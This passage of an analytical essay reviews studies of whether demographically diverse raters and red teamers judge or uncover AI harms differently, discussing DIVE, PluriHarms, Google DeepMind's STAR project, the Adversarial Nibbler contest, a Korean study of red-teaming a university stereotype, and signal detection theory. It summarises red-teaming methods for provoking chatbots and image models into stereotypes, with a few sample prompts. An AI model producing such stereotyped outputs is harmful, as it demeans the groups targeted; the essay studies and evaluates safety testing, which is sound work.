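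The DIVE results don't show how often such disagreement would occur in ordinary testing, because Rastogi, Teh and colleagues deliberately chose disputed pictures. Each picture already had six verdicts, one from the person who submitted it as unsafe and five from the policy raters. The researchers gave priority to pictures whose verdicts were evenly split. All six verdicts were "unsafe" for 44% of the pictures in the original collection, but for only 5.5% of those in DIVE. This selection makes sense for a study of disagreement, but it inflates any count of disputed pictures.

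A more serious problem is that neither the paper nor its appendix compares these counts with counts for randomly formed groups. Any two sets of raters will disagree about some borderline pictures, even if the raters were assigned at random. Repeating the draw 100 times doesn't solve this, because each picture had about 32 ratings, only about six from each of the five ethnic groups. Each draw took five ratings from a group, so it picked nearly the same ones every time. If those six people happened to be unusually strict about a picture, the group would flag it in almost every repetition.

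Suppose, as a simplification, that 40% of people in every ethnic group would flag a certain picture, and that panels decide by majority. The chance that at least four of six randomly chosen people would flag it is about 18%, and in that case a majority of any five of the six would flag it too. The other 26 raters would usually pass it, so the picture would appear on the list of those that only this group flags about 16% of the time, even though the group is no different from anyone else. A collection with 100 such pictures would produce about 16 entries on the list by chance.

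Chance probably doesn't explain everything. It should favour no group in particular, yet women also flagged most of the pictures that men flagged, which fits women's higher average scores. The figure for Latinx raters is more doubtful, since their personal harm scores were slightly below average. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues could test how much chance explains by shuffling the demographic labels, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did, and running the simulation again. The real counts would be strong evidence of group differences if random groups of the same size flagged about five pictures that everyone else passed, but chance would explain nearly all of those counts if the random groups flagged about 20.

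### How much do demographics explain?

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a newer dataset, has fewer raters but more information about each of them. Its 100 raters each scored the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100, which produced 15,000 ratings. The requests ranged across the scale, from a question about the weather in Seattle to one about how to traffic children across borders. Most fell in between, because Li and colleagues wanted cases on which people would disagree.

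The study tested 13 traits: ten background characteristics, such as age, education and experience of online abuse, and three psychological factors built from questionnaires on values, morality and empathy. Ten of the 13 were statistically significant predictors of the scores people gave. People with more experience of online abuse and frequent users of social media gave higher scores. Men, liberals and more educated people gave lower scores. Race and ethnicity, income, religion and sexual orientation weren't among the significant predictors when considered alone.

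Together, the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2.3% of the variation in scores. This rose to 6.9% when the traits were allowed to interact, so that education, for example, could matter more for people with certain values. Demographic traits alone must account for even less. In a separate model, features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues point out that traits could never have explained very much, because most of the variation came from differences between the requests.

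The effects are also less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. Li and colleagues tested the traits with a model that had a term for each request but none for each rater, so it treated 150 answers from one person as 150 independent pieces of evidence about people with that person's traits. Homan and colleagues designed their model to avoid this mistake. Some of the increase to 6.9% could also be due to chance, because the interaction model had 24 predictors and only 100 people.

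Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, used a more careful model on more data. They searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets, including DIVE, D3 and part of DICES, that reported both the raters' demographics and where the raters came from. In six of the eight, age, gender and (where available) ethnicity significantly improved the prediction of ratings after the model allowed for differences between individual raters and items.

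On average, these attributes accounted for about 5% of the variation in strictness between raters, though the figure was 8.9% for DIVE and 7.4% for DICES. These percentages are not directly comparable with the one from PluriHarms, because they exclude the large differences between items. Removing 5% of the variance reduces the standard deviation by only about 2.5%, so knowing a rater's age, gender and ethnicity barely improves a developer's prediction of her strictness.

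Saakyan and colleagues also grouped raters by their countries' values, using a map based on the World Values Survey. The map places countries on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Splitting each scale in the middle gives four quadrants. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items looked unsafe to raters from exactly one quadrant. For example, all five raters from traditional countries in the self-expression half of the map flagged a post calling the Roman Catholic Church disgusting, while none of the eight from secular countries in the same half did.

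The 10% figure depends heavily on how much evidence is required. Saakyan and colleagues included a quadrant if at least three of its members had rated the item, then estimated the probability that most people in that quadrant would call it unsafe. If two out of three flagged it, this probability is about 69%. Because the threshold was 50%, those two votes would be enough to count the item as culturally sensitive if the other quadrants clearly judged it safe. When Saakyan and colleagues raised the threshold to 70%, the share of culturally sensitive items fell to about 3%. They describe their results as a rough estimate, and the lower figure seems safer to rely on.

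### Small effects and borderline verdicts

A trait that explains 2% of the variation in ratings predicts an individual's answer poorly, but it may still change a panel's verdict, which is usually what a developer wants to know. Statistical significance is a separate test of whether an effect is real. With enough ratings, even a tiny effect will be significant, as DIVE's age gap of 0.503 was.

Suppose 42% of one group and 58% of another, equally large group would flag a certain output. Group membership then explains about 2.6% of the variation in their answers, roughly the same as all the traits in PluriHarms. Now suppose a panel drawn entirely from one group votes on the output and the majority decides. The chance that it flags the output is:

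| Panel size | All from the first group | All from the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 58% |
| 5 | 35% | 65% |
| 25 | 21% | 79% |
| 101 | 5% | 95% |

A rater's group only weakly predicts her vote. But as a panel drawn from one group grows, individual differences tend to cancel out while the group's shared tendency remains, so the verdict depends almost entirely on which group the developer asked. Recruiting more raters from the same group makes the verdict more consistent but no more representative. A panel drawn equally from both groups would flag the output about half the time, which at least reflects how divided people are.

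Differences between groups change a panel's verdict only when an output is near the borderline. If 10% of one group and 26% of the other would flag an output, a panel of 25 from either group, deciding by majority vote, would almost always pass it despite the 16-point gap. The practical importance of demographic differences therefore depends on how many outputs are borderline. We can't tell this from the datasets described here, because several of their creators looked for disputed cases. It also depends on the rule for combining votes. If a developer blocks an output when any rater objects, strict individuals matter more than a group's average tendency.

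### Weak, absent and opposite effects

Some studies find no significant demographic effect. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that gender had no significant influence on how people labelled tweets once its statistical model allowed for differences between tweets and between raters. Two of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues examined also showed no significant effect of demographics, although one of the two didn't record ethnicity and so could have missed a difference.

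The results for gender, for example, are mixed. Women gave higher harm scores than men in DIVE and PluriHarms, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a study by Ali and colleagues in which women rated AI responses as more toxic than men did. But in DICES, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of gender alone, and East Asian women were less likely than men to call conversations unsafe. Women may be somewhat stricter on average, but this may not hold for every group of women or every kind of content.

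An average difference of zero can also hide differences in opposite directions. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of how the characteristics of raters and texts combine, cites 2022 research in which more conservative raters judged anti-Black statements to be less toxic than other raters did, but judged posts in African American English to be more toxic. If the ratings of both kinds of post were averaged together, these differences might cancel out and politics would seem to have no effect.

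Which group sees more harm can also depend on whom the output is about. *ModelCitizens* (2025), like the STAR project, compares in-group with out-group raters. It calls a disagreement "missed harm" when only the in-group sees harm and "amplified harm" when only the out-group does. The two groups' toxicity ratings differed significantly. Missed harm was more common for content about Asian people, and amplified harm was more common for content about women, Jewish people or LGBTQ+ people. The two were more evenly balanced for content about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. Adding in-group raters to a panel may therefore reduce the number of outputs it flags.

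## Do testers from different groups find different harms?

Comparing red teamers from different groups shows more directly than comparing raters whether a mixed panel finds harms that a uniform one misses, because red teamers have to think of what to try, while raters judge outputs that someone else has produced. Such comparisons are rare. The closest to a controlled one is STAR, a Google DeepMind project in which in-group and out-group people attacked a language model and rated the results.

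### How STAR worked

In January 2024, Weidinger and colleagues collected 8,360 conversations in which red teamers tried to make a model break a rule in its content policy. The conversations averaged about 16 turns. All 313 participants lived in the United States, and many had more than one role in the study. The number of red teamers is 227 in one passage of the paper and 286 in another, with no explanation of the difference.

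A computer program generated the instructions for each conversation, and the red teamer chose only the topic. The instructions specified which rule to break, how hard to push, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information. If the rule concerned hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, they also named a group to target, which could be one of four racial groups, one of three genders, or a combination such as Black women.

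Weidinger and colleagues planned for in-group members to make half of the attacks on each group, with out-group members as a control. They thought in-group members might imitate malicious users more realistically, because people tend to know the insults and stereotypes aimed at their own group. Two raters then judged on a four-point scale whether the model had broken the rule, and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations and gave another verdict.

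| Measure | In-group | Out-group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who said the model broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | < 0.01 |
| Raters who said it broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

In-group raters flagged hate speech more often. None of the other differences was statistically significant, including both comparisons of attackers.

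### How far to trust the ratings

Weidinger and colleagues also combined the ratings for the two rules. They report in the main text that in-group raters flagged 45% of the conversations and out-group raters 30%, but their tables list the out-group figure as 39% in one place and 38% in another. The tables are probably right, because the reported p-value of 0.01 fits a gap of about six percentage points. With the same number of ratings, a 15-point gap would have produced a p-value far below 0.001. Even 39% is puzzling, since out-group raters flagged 41% of the conversations for each rule separately, and a simple combined rate can't be lower than both. The true gap may be only about four points.

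The instructions could also have raised the in-group figures. Matched raters read that members of a group are the best judges of behaviour that harms it, and that their own survey answers made them "best suited" to judge from certain groups' perspectives. This may have made them look harder for harm or feel more confident about reporting it. Weidinger and colleagues don't report what the mismatched raters read. If those raters saw no such message, part of the nine-point gap for hate speech could come from the wording rather than the raters' experience.

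It is also unclear why out-group members rated any of these conversations. The project planned to send each conversation to members of the group it targeted, and according to a footnote, only those members received them. Yet out-group members rated 38% of the conversations. The project couldn't recruit enough non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men, so perhaps out-group raters filled those gaps. In that case, the two sets of raters judged conversations about different groups, which could explain some of the difference in their ratings.

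In their written reasons, in-group raters more often objected to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes. Out-group raters more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. They were also more likely to excuse a reply because it contained a refusal or a disclaimer. This suggests each group noticed things the other tended to overlook, but Weidinger and colleagues read only a sample of the reasons and give no counts.

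### Why STAR doesn't test discovery

The attack results are evidence against a large in-group advantage at the assigned task. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, puts the in-group's success rate between 9 percentage points below the out-group's and 3 points above it. For breaking any rule, the interval runs from about 1 point below to 13 points above, so a useful in-group advantage is still possible. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the same people made many attacks and the tests don't appear to account for that.

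It isn't clear whether the raters or the red teamers decided which attacks succeeded. The raters judged only the assigned rule and flagged about 40% of these conversations, but 26% to 29% were counted as successful attacks on that rule. The red teamers also recorded whether the model had broken the assigned rule or any other, so the success rates may be based on their judgments. If so, in-group attackers may have had a higher success rate for breaking any rule partly because they judged the same replies more severely.

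Even with perfect data, STAR could show little about who discovers which harms, because its instructions told every red teamer what harm to look for. Suppose a man would never have thought to check how a model talks about Asian women. If his instructions tell him to make it stereotype Asian women, they correct the oversight that an Asian woman on the panel was supposed to correct. The experiment then compares how well the two of them can elicit a harm that someone else has already identified.

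Success rates also don't show whether two groups found the same harms. In-group and out-group attackers could succeed equally often but elicit different stereotypes, which would give a developer good reason to recruit both. Weidinger and colleagues compared the topics of STAR's conversations with those of other red-teaming projects, but they don't report comparing topics between in-group and out-group attackers.

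STAR found that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, and that its behaviour towards combinations of race and gender didn't follow from its behaviour towards each separately. A less systematic project might have missed this. But the finding came from assigning combinations as targets, so it supports choosing carefully what to test more than it supports any particular mix of red teamers.

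No one seems to have published a replication of the attack comparison. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) supports its claim that lived experience gives people expertise by citing the finding that in-group raters saw more harm, but doesn't mention that in-group attackers did no better. It lists a direct comparison of in-group and out-group workers as future research.

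### Targets of a Korean stereotype

Kim and colleagues asked people to red team chatbots for a prejudice they face themselves, the one against people from *jibangdae*, a derogatory Korean word for universities outside the Seoul area. People often presume that graduates of these universities are less competent than graduates of prestigious universities in the capital, which can hurt their chances of getting a job and even of marrying. Many Koreans see this as a fair judgement of merit, because in principle anyone who works hard enough can get into a better university.

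From 117 volunteers, Kim and colleagues chose 20 students and graduates of regional universities who had described being hurt or made uncomfortable by the stereotype. After a short training session, each spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express the stereotype. The participants judged the replies themselves, counting 52 of their 82 attempts as successes and 16 as failures. They couldn't decide about the other 14.

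Participants drew heavily on their own lives. One, a private tutor, had heard from older colleagues that parents in one neighbourhood wanted only graduates of prestigious universities. He turned this into a scenario, and the chatbot added insults about the tutor's appearance and lack of confidence that he hadn't suggested. Other participants asked follow-up questions when a reply caused the same unease as something a person had once said to them.

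Some of the replies were crude abuse that any Korean speaker would recognise, but others were easier to overlook. The most common problem, which Kim and colleagues counted 35 times, was that the reply assumed regional graduates were inferior. In 27 cases the chatbot described discrimination against them as a fact of life without criticising it. Some replies advised graduates to overcome the prejudice by their own efforts, which an outsider might consider helpful but the participants considered harmful.

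The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that outsiders would have missed any of this. One participant was sure that people who hadn't experienced the stereotype "can't ask deeper questions", but she couldn't know what they would have asked. Graduates of universities in Seoul would have been an obvious comparison group. They have presumably heard the stereotype many times, and some must have repeated it, so they might have been just as good at eliciting it. But they might have objected to fewer of the subtle replies.

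The participants also knew which stereotype to look for, as STAR's red teamers did. It had been identified by the researchers, who worked in Daejeon and Daegu, both outside the Seoul area. Their location may have helped them think of a prejudice that a team in California would probably never have considered. If so, the study better illustrates how background affects the choice of what to test than how it affects red teaming.

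Participants judged their own attempts, so it is also unclear whether those who reported more harm found more of it or judged more severely. Participants with higher scores for detecting bias recorded more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.49). They may have been better at provoking the chatbot, or they may have counted replies as successes that others would have called failures. Having outsiders rate the same 82 conversations would have helped settle this.

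### What the work costs the testers

Kim and colleagues gave participants psychological questionnaires before and after the task. Distress rose sharply, by 1.08 standard deviations of the individual changes, and negative feelings rose by almost as much. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma attached to their universities (0.71). Their regard for their group fell (0.47), though this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and came from one of many tests. Personal self-esteem and positive feelings didn't change significantly.

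Several participants took the chatbot's insults as society's opinion of them, because it had learned from so many people's writing. One said that when the AI speaks, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20, whose worrying reactions included a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that their future might not turn out well.

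The researchers had tried to prevent this. They excluded seven volunteers whose answers suggested a risk of renewed trauma, had people trained in counselling psychology watch for signs of distress, and offered a guided meditation afterwards. Participants could stop at any time and still receive full pay. Only one stopped early, by ten minutes, and 14 thought the session was too short. Many were proud of successful attacks even when the replies hurt them, and some were comforted when an attack failed because the chatbot had defended people like them.

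Kim and colleagues acknowledge that without a control group they can't tell how much of the effect came from attacks on the participants' own identity and how much from reading offensive material in general. People from Seoul might have felt worse too after 45 minutes of trying to elicit abuse. The study also doesn't show how long the effects lasted, and professional red teamers may do this work for months.

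The distress may also affect what testers report. When a chatbot backed up the stereotype with statistics or a confident argument, many participants put their discomfort aside and marked the reply as safe because they wanted to be objective. The argument for mixed panels depends on testers reporting what they notice, so a developer who recruits people for their experience of a prejudice may lose some of the benefit if those people don't trust their own reactions.

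### An open contest

The online challenge Adversarial Nibbler gave red teamers more freedom by not naming a group to attack. The organisers asked for harmless-looking descriptions that made a text-to-image model produce a harmful picture. Participants could choose from four broad categories of harm, or choose "other" and explain what they had found. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round, which ran from July to October 2023. Of the 214 people who tried the system, 88 submitted a total of about 1,500 pictures.

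The submitters put 407 pictures in the category of stereotypes and bias, but the trained raters who checked the submissions rarely agreed with them. At least one of the five raters per picture chose this category for 150 pictures, at least two for 22, and three or more for only 3. The raters agreed with the submitters much more on sexual content. The submitters marked 821 pictures as sexually explicit, and three or more raters did so for 769. Quaye and colleagues suspect that personal background and experience affect what people recognise as a stereotype. They also think their 14 raters were probably much less diverse than the submitters.

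This fits with the submitters having noticed harms that others would miss, but there are other explanations. Each submitter saw up to 12 pictures for every description, while the raters judged one picture at a time. If all 12 pictures of people from some country show them as poor, the stereotype is obvious, but any one of the pictures may look harmless by itself. The raters' training could also have given them a narrower idea of what counts as a stereotype.

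Quaye and colleagues also report wide disagreement about which communities the pictures affected, but some of those figures look wrong. Submitters marked 86 pictures as targeting people because of their body type, while three or more raters apparently did so for 1,351, nearly nine-tenths of the collection. A mistake in the table seems more likely than such a large difference in perspective.

Nobody recorded the demographics of individual contestants, so we can't tell whether the contested stereotypes came mainly from members of the groups depicted. Even the estimate that 57% of contestants came from North America is based on visits to the website, not on the 88 people who submitted pictures. Some contestants may also have held back pictures whose harm only their own community would recognise, because they earned points for each rater who agreed that a picture was unsafe.

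One contestant tried more than 7,000 descriptions and submitted about 37% of the pictures. With a share that large, one person's habits can easily be mistaken for those of the whole panel. Quaye and colleagues limited that person's influence on their analysis by using random samples of the submissions. The imbalance also affects the comparison with the student red teamers in Ghana, Nigeria and India. Rastogi and colleagues found that many of the contest's prompts were unlike anything the students had written, and that these came mostly from a single contestant.

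### Local knowledge in four regions

The students' project is still the best evidence that people in different places look for different things. Rastogi and colleagues used the same submission form as the contest, and the students had to explain what was wrong with each picture. A student in Ghana asked for an Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery. The Ewe are a West African people, but the model drew a White man operating on a sheep. A student in Karnataka, in southern India, asked for children greeting their elders with respect and got a child shaking hands with an elderly person, when the custom is to touch the elder's feet. Most Americans would probably see nothing wrong with the handshake.

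Students also reported pictures of people wearing sandals in a temple, the Indian flag used as a blanket, and peacocks kept as pets, which is illegal in India. Rastogi and colleagues call this normative dissonance, a mismatch between the usual categories of AI safety and what a community considers wrong. The researchers found these cases by reading comments from students who had chosen "other" as the type of harm or attack. They left the Nigerian comments out of this analysis because there were too few.

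Outsiders can find some harms of this kind. The mostly North American contestants in Adversarial Nibbler had already found pictures that violated religious rules about food and drink, such as a Jewish person eating a cheeseburger. Rules this famous are easy for outsiders to know about. A panel's location should matter more for customs that few outsiders have heard of, such as how a child in Karnataka should greet an elder.

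The contest's prompts also mentioned specific cultures more often than the students' did (74% compared with 58%). The contest's references were more often to art, while the students wrote more about food, places, rituals and social relations. Counting cultural references alone would have made the contest look more culturally informed.

Comparing the four student groups with each other is fairer than comparing them with the contest, because all four had similar training. The two Indian groups submitted more pictures about religion, and the Ghanaian and Nigerian groups submitted more about race or ethnicity. But the universities in India paid a fixed group of students and set weekly quotas, while those in Ghana and Nigeria paid for each prompt. It is hard to see how this would lead the Indian groups to focus on religion, so location is the more likely explanation. The differences in pay could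 more easily have affected how many similar prompts each student submitted.

These results make it plausible that uniform panels miss local harms, but they don't prove it. Local supervisors checked the submissions, and Rastogi and colleagues compared the students' judgements with those of safety software, not of outsiders looking at the same pictures.

### Language

Language is the clearest case where people from one place can find faults that others can't. A tester who speaks only English is unlikely to discover that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Tamil. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Humane Intelligence held a red-teaming exercise covering nine countries in the Asia-Pacific region. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes it as the first of its kind to be both multilingual and multicultural. Testers made models misbehave more often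 in regional languages than in English, according to *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026).

This finding compares languages, not testers. If a bilingual person succeeds more often in her first language than in English, the model may be weaker in that language, and anyone else who spoke it might have done as well. That is still a good reason to recruit people who speak the languages a model will be used in, but it depends on their knowledge of the language, which a Norwegian who had learned Thai would also have.

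*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* also argues that such exercises can draw on the diversity of a whole country or region to find testers who understand local norms and values. The exercise would have supported this claim more directly if outsiders with the same language skills had tested the same models, because that comparison could have shown how much the testers' cultural knowledge added to their command of the language.

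A test by Rastogi and colleagues suggests that safety software may be erratic in mixed languages without being weaker overall. They took students' prompts that mixed English with a local language, translated the local words into English, and ran both versions through two programs that look for harmful text. One program, Perspective API, flagged 5.3% of the prompts only in the English version and 5.0% only in the mixed version, so it flagged almost the same share of each. But someone who tested only in English would have missed the mistakes it made with the mixed versions, such as flagging a prompt about a man holding a rope when the word for rope wasn't in English.

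### Users and disabled testers

Weidinger and colleagues compared about 3,200 conversations that ordinary users had flagged as undesirable with conversations from three red-teaming projects: STAR, Anthropic's early project and a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. A program sorted all the conversations into 20 groups by similarity. About 13% of the users' conversations were in a group about software and image analysis, compared with only 12 of more than 11,600 red-team conversations. Another 30% were in a group about advice and recommendations, compared with less than 1% of the red-team conversations.

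Red teams had therefore hardly tested some of the subjects that caused real users trouble. This gap may have nothing to do with demographics. The users wanted help with daily tasks, whereas the red teamers were trying to provoke bad responses, and STAR's red teamers couldn't upload files. "Undesirable" is also broader than "harmful", because the users flagged many conversations in which the model had merely refused a request. The comparison shows that several red teams shared gaps in coverage, but because nobody recorded who the users were, it can't show that more diverse red teams would have filled them.

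Studies of disabled testers usually show who took part and what they noticed, but not what other people would have noticed. Gadiraju and colleagues' focus groups and Xu and colleagues' study of demeaning pictures both found harms that matter, but neither had non-disabled testers look at the same outputs.

STAR came close to providing the missing comparison. About 44% of its participants reported a disability or health condition, including anxiety and depression, and more than a fifth reported a physical or sensory one. This is a much larger share than in Anthropic's early project. But the instructions assigned target groups only by race and gender. With so many disabled and non-disabled participants, Weidinger and colleagues could have asked both groups to look for harms to disabled people, then checked which harms only the disabled testers found.

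## When groups disagree, has one of them seen something the others missed?

One group can flag more outputs than another without noticing anything the other missed. In-group raters in STAR flagged hate speech more often than out-group raters, and women in DIVE gave pictures higher harm scores than men did, but neither result shows why.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a reference letter for a Black job applicant, and the letter describes her as "remarkably articulate". One rater, a woman, flags it and another, a man, passes it. There are at least four possible explanations:

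- She has better sensitivity, meaning that she is better at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones. She knows that people have often praised Black speakers this way, as if their fluency were a surprise. He has never heard of this and sees only a compliment.
- She has a lower threshold, so she needs less apparent harm before she flags something. Both of them suspect that the phrase is condescending, but neither is sure. She flags it to be safe, and he gives the chatbot the benefit of the doubt.
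- They have different values. Both are certain that the phrase is condescending, but he thinks a well-meant remark does no real harm.
- One of them misread the instructions, or their answers are unstable. He may have taken "harmful" to mean dangerous, like a recipe for a bomb. Or either of them might have answered differently if the same letter had come up an hour later.

A disagreement means that one rater saw something another missed only if it arises because one is better at detecting harm. Raters can also disagree because they hold different attitudes or interpret the instructions differently. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic, though most of them presumably recognised the insults. Instructions leave plenty of room for interpretation. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement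 Among Data Labelers* (2021) collected 98 definitions of hate speech and, from interviews with researchers, identified eight things people consider when they judge it, including who is speaking, who the target is and what effect the words have.

### Separating sensitivity from threshold

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate sensitivity from threshold. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applies the theory to people who label online content. The paper dates the theory to the 1940s and 1950s and lists military radar, medical diagnosis and policing among its uses.

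The theory assumes that each output gives a rater an impression of how harmful it is. Violating outputs, meaning those that really are harmful, tend to give stronger impressions than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap. The rater flags every output that gives an impression stronger than her threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more violating outputs but also flags more harmless ones. *Defining and Detecting Toxicity on Social Media* (2021) argues that culture can affect where people set this threshold.

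Let H be the share of violating outputs that a panel flags, and F the share of harmless ones. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, the panel's sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 0.99. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* uses the same formula to measure how well people tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. The threshold is −z(F) standard deviations from the average harmless output.

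Suppose three panels judge the same 100 violating and 100 harmless outputs:

| Panel | Violating outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 0.52 − (−0.52) = 1.05 | 0.52 |
| B | 84 | 50 | 0.99 − 0 = 0.99 | 0 |
| C | 84 | 30 | 0.99 − (−0.52) = 1.52 | 0.52 |

Panel B flags the most outputs, 134 compared with A's 100, and catches 14 more of the violating ones. But it is no better than A at telling violating outputs from harmless ones. If A lowered its threshold to B's level, it would flag about 85 violating and 50 harmless outputs, almost the same as B. Panel C is better than A at telling them apart. It catches 84 violating outputs, as many as B, with no more false alarms than A. To catch that many, A would have to flag about 48 harmless outputs.

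If the developer had shown the panels only violating outputs, B and C would have looked identical. Studies that use outputs somebody has already reported as harmful may likewise include too few harmless outputs to reveal a panel's false alarms.

If a missed harm is much worse than a false alarm, panel B's low threshold may make it more useful than panel A. However, the developer could get the same result without recruiting anyone new by telling panel A to flag anything doubtful.

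These figures are also imprecise. If A and C had judged separate samples of this size, a 95% confidence interval for the difference in their sensitivity would run from about −0.07 to 1.0. Real impressions also may not follow two bell curves. A panel might recognise common slurs at once but overlook every slur from an unfamiliar region, so its impressions of violating outputs would form two clusters. *Fairness On The Ground* warns that the theory gives wrong estimates of the threshold when impressions have three peaks instead of two.

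### A group difference with known answers

Psychologists have used signal detection to study a case in which groups disagreed and the researchers knew the right answers. Black Americans tend to see more racism in current events than White Americans do. In *The Marley Hypothesis*, Jessica Nelson, Glenn Adams and Phia Salter asked whether this is partly because Black Americans know more about past racism.

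The Association for Psychological Science's *Claims of “Post-Racial” Society and Other Denials of Racism* describes a study in which 199 White and 74 Black students judged whether statements about past racist incidents were true. Some incidents were well documented, and others were plausible but invented. The Black students accepted more of the true statements than the White students did, but not more of the false ones. If they had simply been readier to believe in racism, they would have accepted more of both, so they resembled panel C, not panel B. Their greater knowledge partly explained why they saw more racism in the present.

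The White students attended a university in the Midwest and the Black students attended two historically Black universities, so differences in what they had studied may explain some of the gap. *Ignoring history, denying racism* found a similar gap among students at one racially diverse university. But *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism* reports two replications in another region where the knowledge gap was much smaller and not statistically significant. Rojas Melo Silva, Salter and Bonam (2025) found that, among people who identified strongly with their racial group, knowledge of voting-rights history helped explain the racial gap in perceptions of racism and voter suppression.

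Knowledge also varies within a race. According to *Ignorance of History and Political Differences in Perception of Racism* (2022), White Republicans knew less about past racism than White Democrats and saw less racism in the present. Race is therefore an unreliable guide to who knows this history. A developer who needs raters with that knowledge could give applicants a short test on it.

### Who decides which outputs are harmful?

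Nobody has an independent record of which chatbot replies are harmful, so developers can't check a panel's verdicts against one. Using the diverse panel's verdicts as the right answers would assume that this panel missed the least, which is what developers are trying to find out.

Suppose panel B is the diverse one and its verdicts become the standard. Then 134 of the 200 outputs count as harmful, B has made no errors, and A has missed at least 34 harms. If A's verdicts are the standard instead, A has made no errors and B has raised at least 34 false alarms. A majority vote of all the raters wouldn't solve the problem, because it would favour whichever group supplied the most people. Existing software wouldn't solve it either. *Annotators with Attitudes* found that Perspective API's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of people with more racist beliefs.

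Some statistical models can estimate how strict raters are without any standard. The simplest, the Rasch model, is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − α

where p is the probability that a rater flags a comment, θ is how hateful the comment is and α is the rater's threshold. If θ is 1, a rater whose threshold is 0 will flag the comment 73% of the time, and one whose threshold is 1.5 will flag it 38% of the time. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a fuller version for questions with several possible answers. It calls the threshold "severity", so a more severe rater, confusingly, flags less.

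The model estimates θ from the ratings themselves. If every rater overlooks a regional slur, θ will be too low, and the model cannot correct it. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) accepts that raters can agree and still be biased. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) interprets its Rasch scores cautiously for the same reason. Psychologists normally call such scores "ability", but there were no correct answers, so the researchers treated the scores only as a tendency to flag.

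They also gave each participant eight scores, one for comments about each of eight social groups. Scores like these can help narrow down why people disagree. Someone who flags more comments than others do about every group probably has a low threshold for flagging. Someone who flags more only when the comments are about one group may know or care more about that group, but the scores can't show which.

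Settling the matter requires a standard from outside the panels. For the reference letter, researchers could check whether people write "remarkably articulate" more often about Black applicants than about equally fluent White ones. They could also send employers the letter with and without the phrase and count the interview invitations each version receives. The results would be morally relevant, and people who disagree about racism could still accept them. But they wouldn't determine how many lost interviews make a phrase harmful, and hardly any single output would justify the cost of such an experiment.

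Asking the people affected would be cheaper, for instance by showing the letter to a few hundred Black professionals. They could not be the panel's own in-group evaluators, because then the developer would be using the panel's opinions to check the panel. They would also need to be typical of the people affected, and Táíwò's argument about who gets into the room suggests that this is hard to arrange.

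A written policy is easier to apply. It might forbid letters that present someone's competence as surprising for a member of their group. But a policy covers only the harms its writers thought of. If a panel flags a picture as a bad omen and the policy doesn't mention omens, the flag counts against the panel as a false alarm, even though finding harms that others missed is supposed to be the reason for having a diverse panel.

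Raters could also exchange reasons, as Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend, and the developer could use the verdicts they then agree on. If the man who passed the letter changes his mind when he learns the history of the phrase, he had probably missed a fact. But people also change their answers to please a majority or a confident colleague, so the raters' agreement is more convincing if people outside the discussion also accept their reasons.

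### When the experience is part of the harm

Under these standards, an output is harmful or harmless regardless of how raters feel about it. But if a chatbot's joke humiliates blind people, the humiliation is much of what is wrong with it. A blind rater who feels humiliated has suffered that harm herself, so it makes little sense to ask whether she detected it correctly.

In-group raters then have an advantage, because they can report their own reactions while everyone else has to guess. The distinction between sensitivity and threshold also matters less. If members of one group are more easily hurt, perhaps because they have heard the same insult many times, the output does hurt them more.

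Even so, Black raters in DICES disagreed with one another about the lynching-tree conversation, so one person's reaction doesn't establish how a group feels. Researchers can use a separate sample to estimate how many members of a group would find an output hurtful, then check how well a panel predicts that number. Out-group raters may be fairly good at this, since men and White raters in DIVE gave higher scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves.

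Harm can't consist entirely of experience, either. The applicant might lose the job because of her letter without ever reading it. Others may feel unharmed because they have come to accept a stereotype about themselves, as Collins warned. If feeling hurt always made an output harmful, an in-group rater who honestly reported her feelings could never raise a false alarm.

### Values and the perception of risk

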